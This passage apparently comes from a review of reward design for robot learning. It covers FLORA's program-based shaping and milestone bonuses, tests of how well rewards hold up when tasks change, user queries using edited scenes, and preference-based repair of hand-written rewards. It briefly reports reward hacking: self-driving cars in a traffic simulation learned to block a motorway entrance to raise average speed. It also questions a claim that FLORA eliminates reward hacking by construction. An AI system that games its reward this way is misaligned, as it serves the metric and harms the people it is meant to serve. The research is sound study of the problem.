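A separate signal gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and the program only supplies the potential Φ for the shaping formula. A bad program may slow the robot's learning, but in theory shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee is relative to the completion signal, so Xu, Sun and colleagues overstate it when they describe the method as "eliminating reward hacking by construction". On their real arm, a classifier produces this signal, and if it accepted a half-open box, shaping would not correct the mistake.

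Ordinary shaping also has the practical drawback that the robot keeps no reward for progress it later loses. Suppose the program's output rises from 0 to 0.8 as the robot lifts a peg, then returns to 0 when the robot drops it. Ignoring discounting, shaping adds 0.8 and then subtracts it, so the total is the same as if the robot had never touched the peg. FLORA therefore adds a second potential that depends on the highest milestone reached so far. With milestones at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and a bonus of 1 for each, the failed attempt keeps a total of 3 because it reached the first three milestones.

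The proof that milestones leave the best policy unchanged assumes that the task continues indefinitely, so that discounting gradually cancels the bonus for reaching them. At γ = 0.9, a robot that has reached three milestones and makes no further progress loses (1 − 0.9) × 3 = 0.3 at each step. If an attempt ends and the training algorithm treats the end as final, part of the bonus remains and the best policy may change.

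### How FLORA did on changed tasks

Xu, Sun and colleagues first tested FLORA on eight simulated tasks. They mixed successful attempts with partial successes and random movements, then measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and the simulator's reward. The strongest alternative was a version of ReWiND that had also trained on the five demonstrations of each task.

| Conditions | Frame-order correlation, FLORA | Ranking, FLORA | Ranking, ReWiND |
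|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Object and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera rotated 30° | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects recoloured and resized | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA ranked attempts best in every condition, but its ranking score fell by a sixth to a third when conditions changed. It did worst with recoloured and resized objects, although the program never receives colours. One possible reason is that the networks that find and track the points still work from images.

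The tests on a real arm are stronger evidence, because the robot trained against the old reward in the new conditions. The task was to open a box with a hinged lid. The table gives successes out of 20 after 30 minutes of training.

| Change | FLORA | ReWiND | Completion signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved 5 cm in each direction | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Box moved 10 cm in each direction | 19 | 0 | 0 |
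| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| First new box | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Second new box | 17 | 0 | 0 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The completion signal alone never produced a success in this time, so the successes depended on the program's guidance. But both new boxes had the same kind of hinge as the original. The researchers did not test a sliding lid or a latch, which would have changed the movement that the program measures.

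They did break another assumption, that the demonstrations are varied and mostly good. On a simulated lever task, they collected demonstrations from the full range of positions, half of it or an eighth. In familiar positions, the ranking score stayed near 0.9 whichever set they used. After they moved the lever, the score was 0.92 with full coverage, 0.71 with half and 0.17 with an eighth, a drop that testing only in familiar positions would not have revealed.

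FLORA still worked when three of its five demonstrations were clumsy. When all five were clumsy, its ranking score in new positions was only 0.13, even though its frame-order correlation was a perfect 1.00. Other reward models showed a milder form of this weakness on robot video.

The researchers attribute much of FLORA's robustness to the program's fixed logic. To test this, they gave the same tracked points to a neural network. In familiar conditions, the network's ranking score was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. In new positions, the gap was much smaller, with 0.52 for the network and 0.57 for the program. The program was clearly better at recognising failures, but the comparison is weak evidence that fixed logic is the main reason the reward still works in new positions.

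FLORA also assumes that good behaviour always moves forward. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, and shaping penalises the retreat. Shaping may leave the best policy unchanged in theory, but a robot with an hour of practice might never find it. The same problem arises if the demonstrations show four table legs being attached in one order when any order would work.

### Asking the user which changes matter

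A reward that ignores appearance will be wrong when appearance matters to the owner. Tracked points on a mug, for example, would not show whether it was glass or ceramic. Peng and colleagues let the user decide whether appearance matters.

After a robot fails, the user demonstrates the right behaviour once. The system then looks for the smallest edit to the image of the scene that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration. If the policy fails with a glass mug but behaves correctly once the image shows a ceramic one, the glass probably caused the failure. The system shows the user both versions and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the system copies the demonstration with the mug in every material available to it and trains the policy on the copies. This changes the policy, not the reward, but a reward model would need the same information.

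Peng and colleagues tested the questions with 20 people in three simulated settings, including one where a robot arm puts objects on a table. In a pilot study without edited scenes, none of the five participants identified the cause of a failure better than chance. In the main study, people were significantly more accurate with the edited scenes. When a change mattered for the task, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of these cases, the system would have taught the robot to ignore something important.

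The researchers told participants what the robot was supposed to do, so the study doesn't show how well people can express their own wishes. The system also needs an image editor and a list of features that might change. In some trials the actual change, such as a goal in a new place, was not on the list, so the correct answer was that no listed feature was responsible, and the system had nothing to vary.

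### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Preference-based reward repair uses preferences about behaviour to change the reward directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward an engineer wrote by hand and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its rollouts with those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. A neural network then learns the correction from all the comparisons so far.

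If the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, the fitting procedure keeps the corrections for both rollouts small. If the ranking was wrong, it tends to lower the worse rollout's score rather than raise the better one's. For example, suppose the written reward gives actions A, B and C scores of 10, 8 and 3, but B is really the best and A the worst. The first policy chooses A, the reference policy always chooses C, and the labeller prefers C. Lowering A below 3 leaves B with the highest score, so the next policy chooses B. Raising C above 10 would also have fit the labeller's preference, but the policy would have settled on C.

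The procedure can also stop too early. If a fourth action, D, had a written score of 2 but was better than B, the policy would still settle on B, because each new comparison would confirm that B beats C and nobody would try D.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repair in simulations of traffic, blood glucose control and a pandemic, and in a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. They generated the comparisons from the simulators' true rewards instead of using human labellers, and they did not use a physical robot. In the traffic simulation, the written reward was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that nobody could merge. The pandemic reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

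Repair matched or beat the alternatives in all four simulations, usually with fewer comparisons. One alternative, residual reward modelling, also learns a correction, and other researchers had found it useful for robot manipulation. It lacked both the restraint on changes and the reference policy, and it was often less stable.

In a further experiment in the tomato grid, repair that started from a random reward did not reach near-optimal behaviour, so the written reward has to contain some useful information. In another, performance fell when the researchers made the simulated labeller much noisier. For example, the labeller's accuracy dropped to 75% on a pair it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time.

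In the retraining tests described earlier, much longer training undid the repair in the glucose simulation, but performance held up in the traffic simulation and improved in the pandemic simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair, but an owner whose robot keeps learning at home could not follow that advice.

These retraining tests used the same simulated environments, so they are evidence about optimisation-induced shift but do not show whether a repaired reward would work on another road or for another patient.

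### Homes, roads and workplaces

These tests come closest to workplace conditions. Switching a packing line to a new box or remounting a camera causes much the same changes as those in FLORA's tests on the arm. But in a workplace, hands also block the camera's view, and Xu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that blocked views may degrade the reward. They kept the gripper and objects visible in their simulated tests.

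Moving a robot to a new home changes the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera's view at once. Xu, Sun and colleagues tested such changes one at a time. Amin and colleagues varied objects and layouts together, but with correct names for every object. Du and colleagues came closest to the variety of ordinary life, using videos that people had filmed from their own viewpoint while washing dishes, cleaning cars or gardening. After fine-tuning, Flamingo judged 99% of the training clips correctly but only 62% of clips from new videos, where guessing would give 50%. Current vision-language models would probably do better, but even a high score would not show that a model recognises a robot's mistakes, because the clips showed people and the negative examples came from the moments before an action was complete.

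The only road test in these works is the traffic simulation, which did not include new road layouts, bad weather or unfamiliar drivers. The tests also mostly vary how things look and where they are. None set out to measure the effect of a heavier mug, a slippery floor or a stiffer arm, although demonstrations under several dynamics are meant to prepare a reward for such changes. A new home can bring changes like these that can't be seen, and a reward that ignores appearance gives no protection against them.
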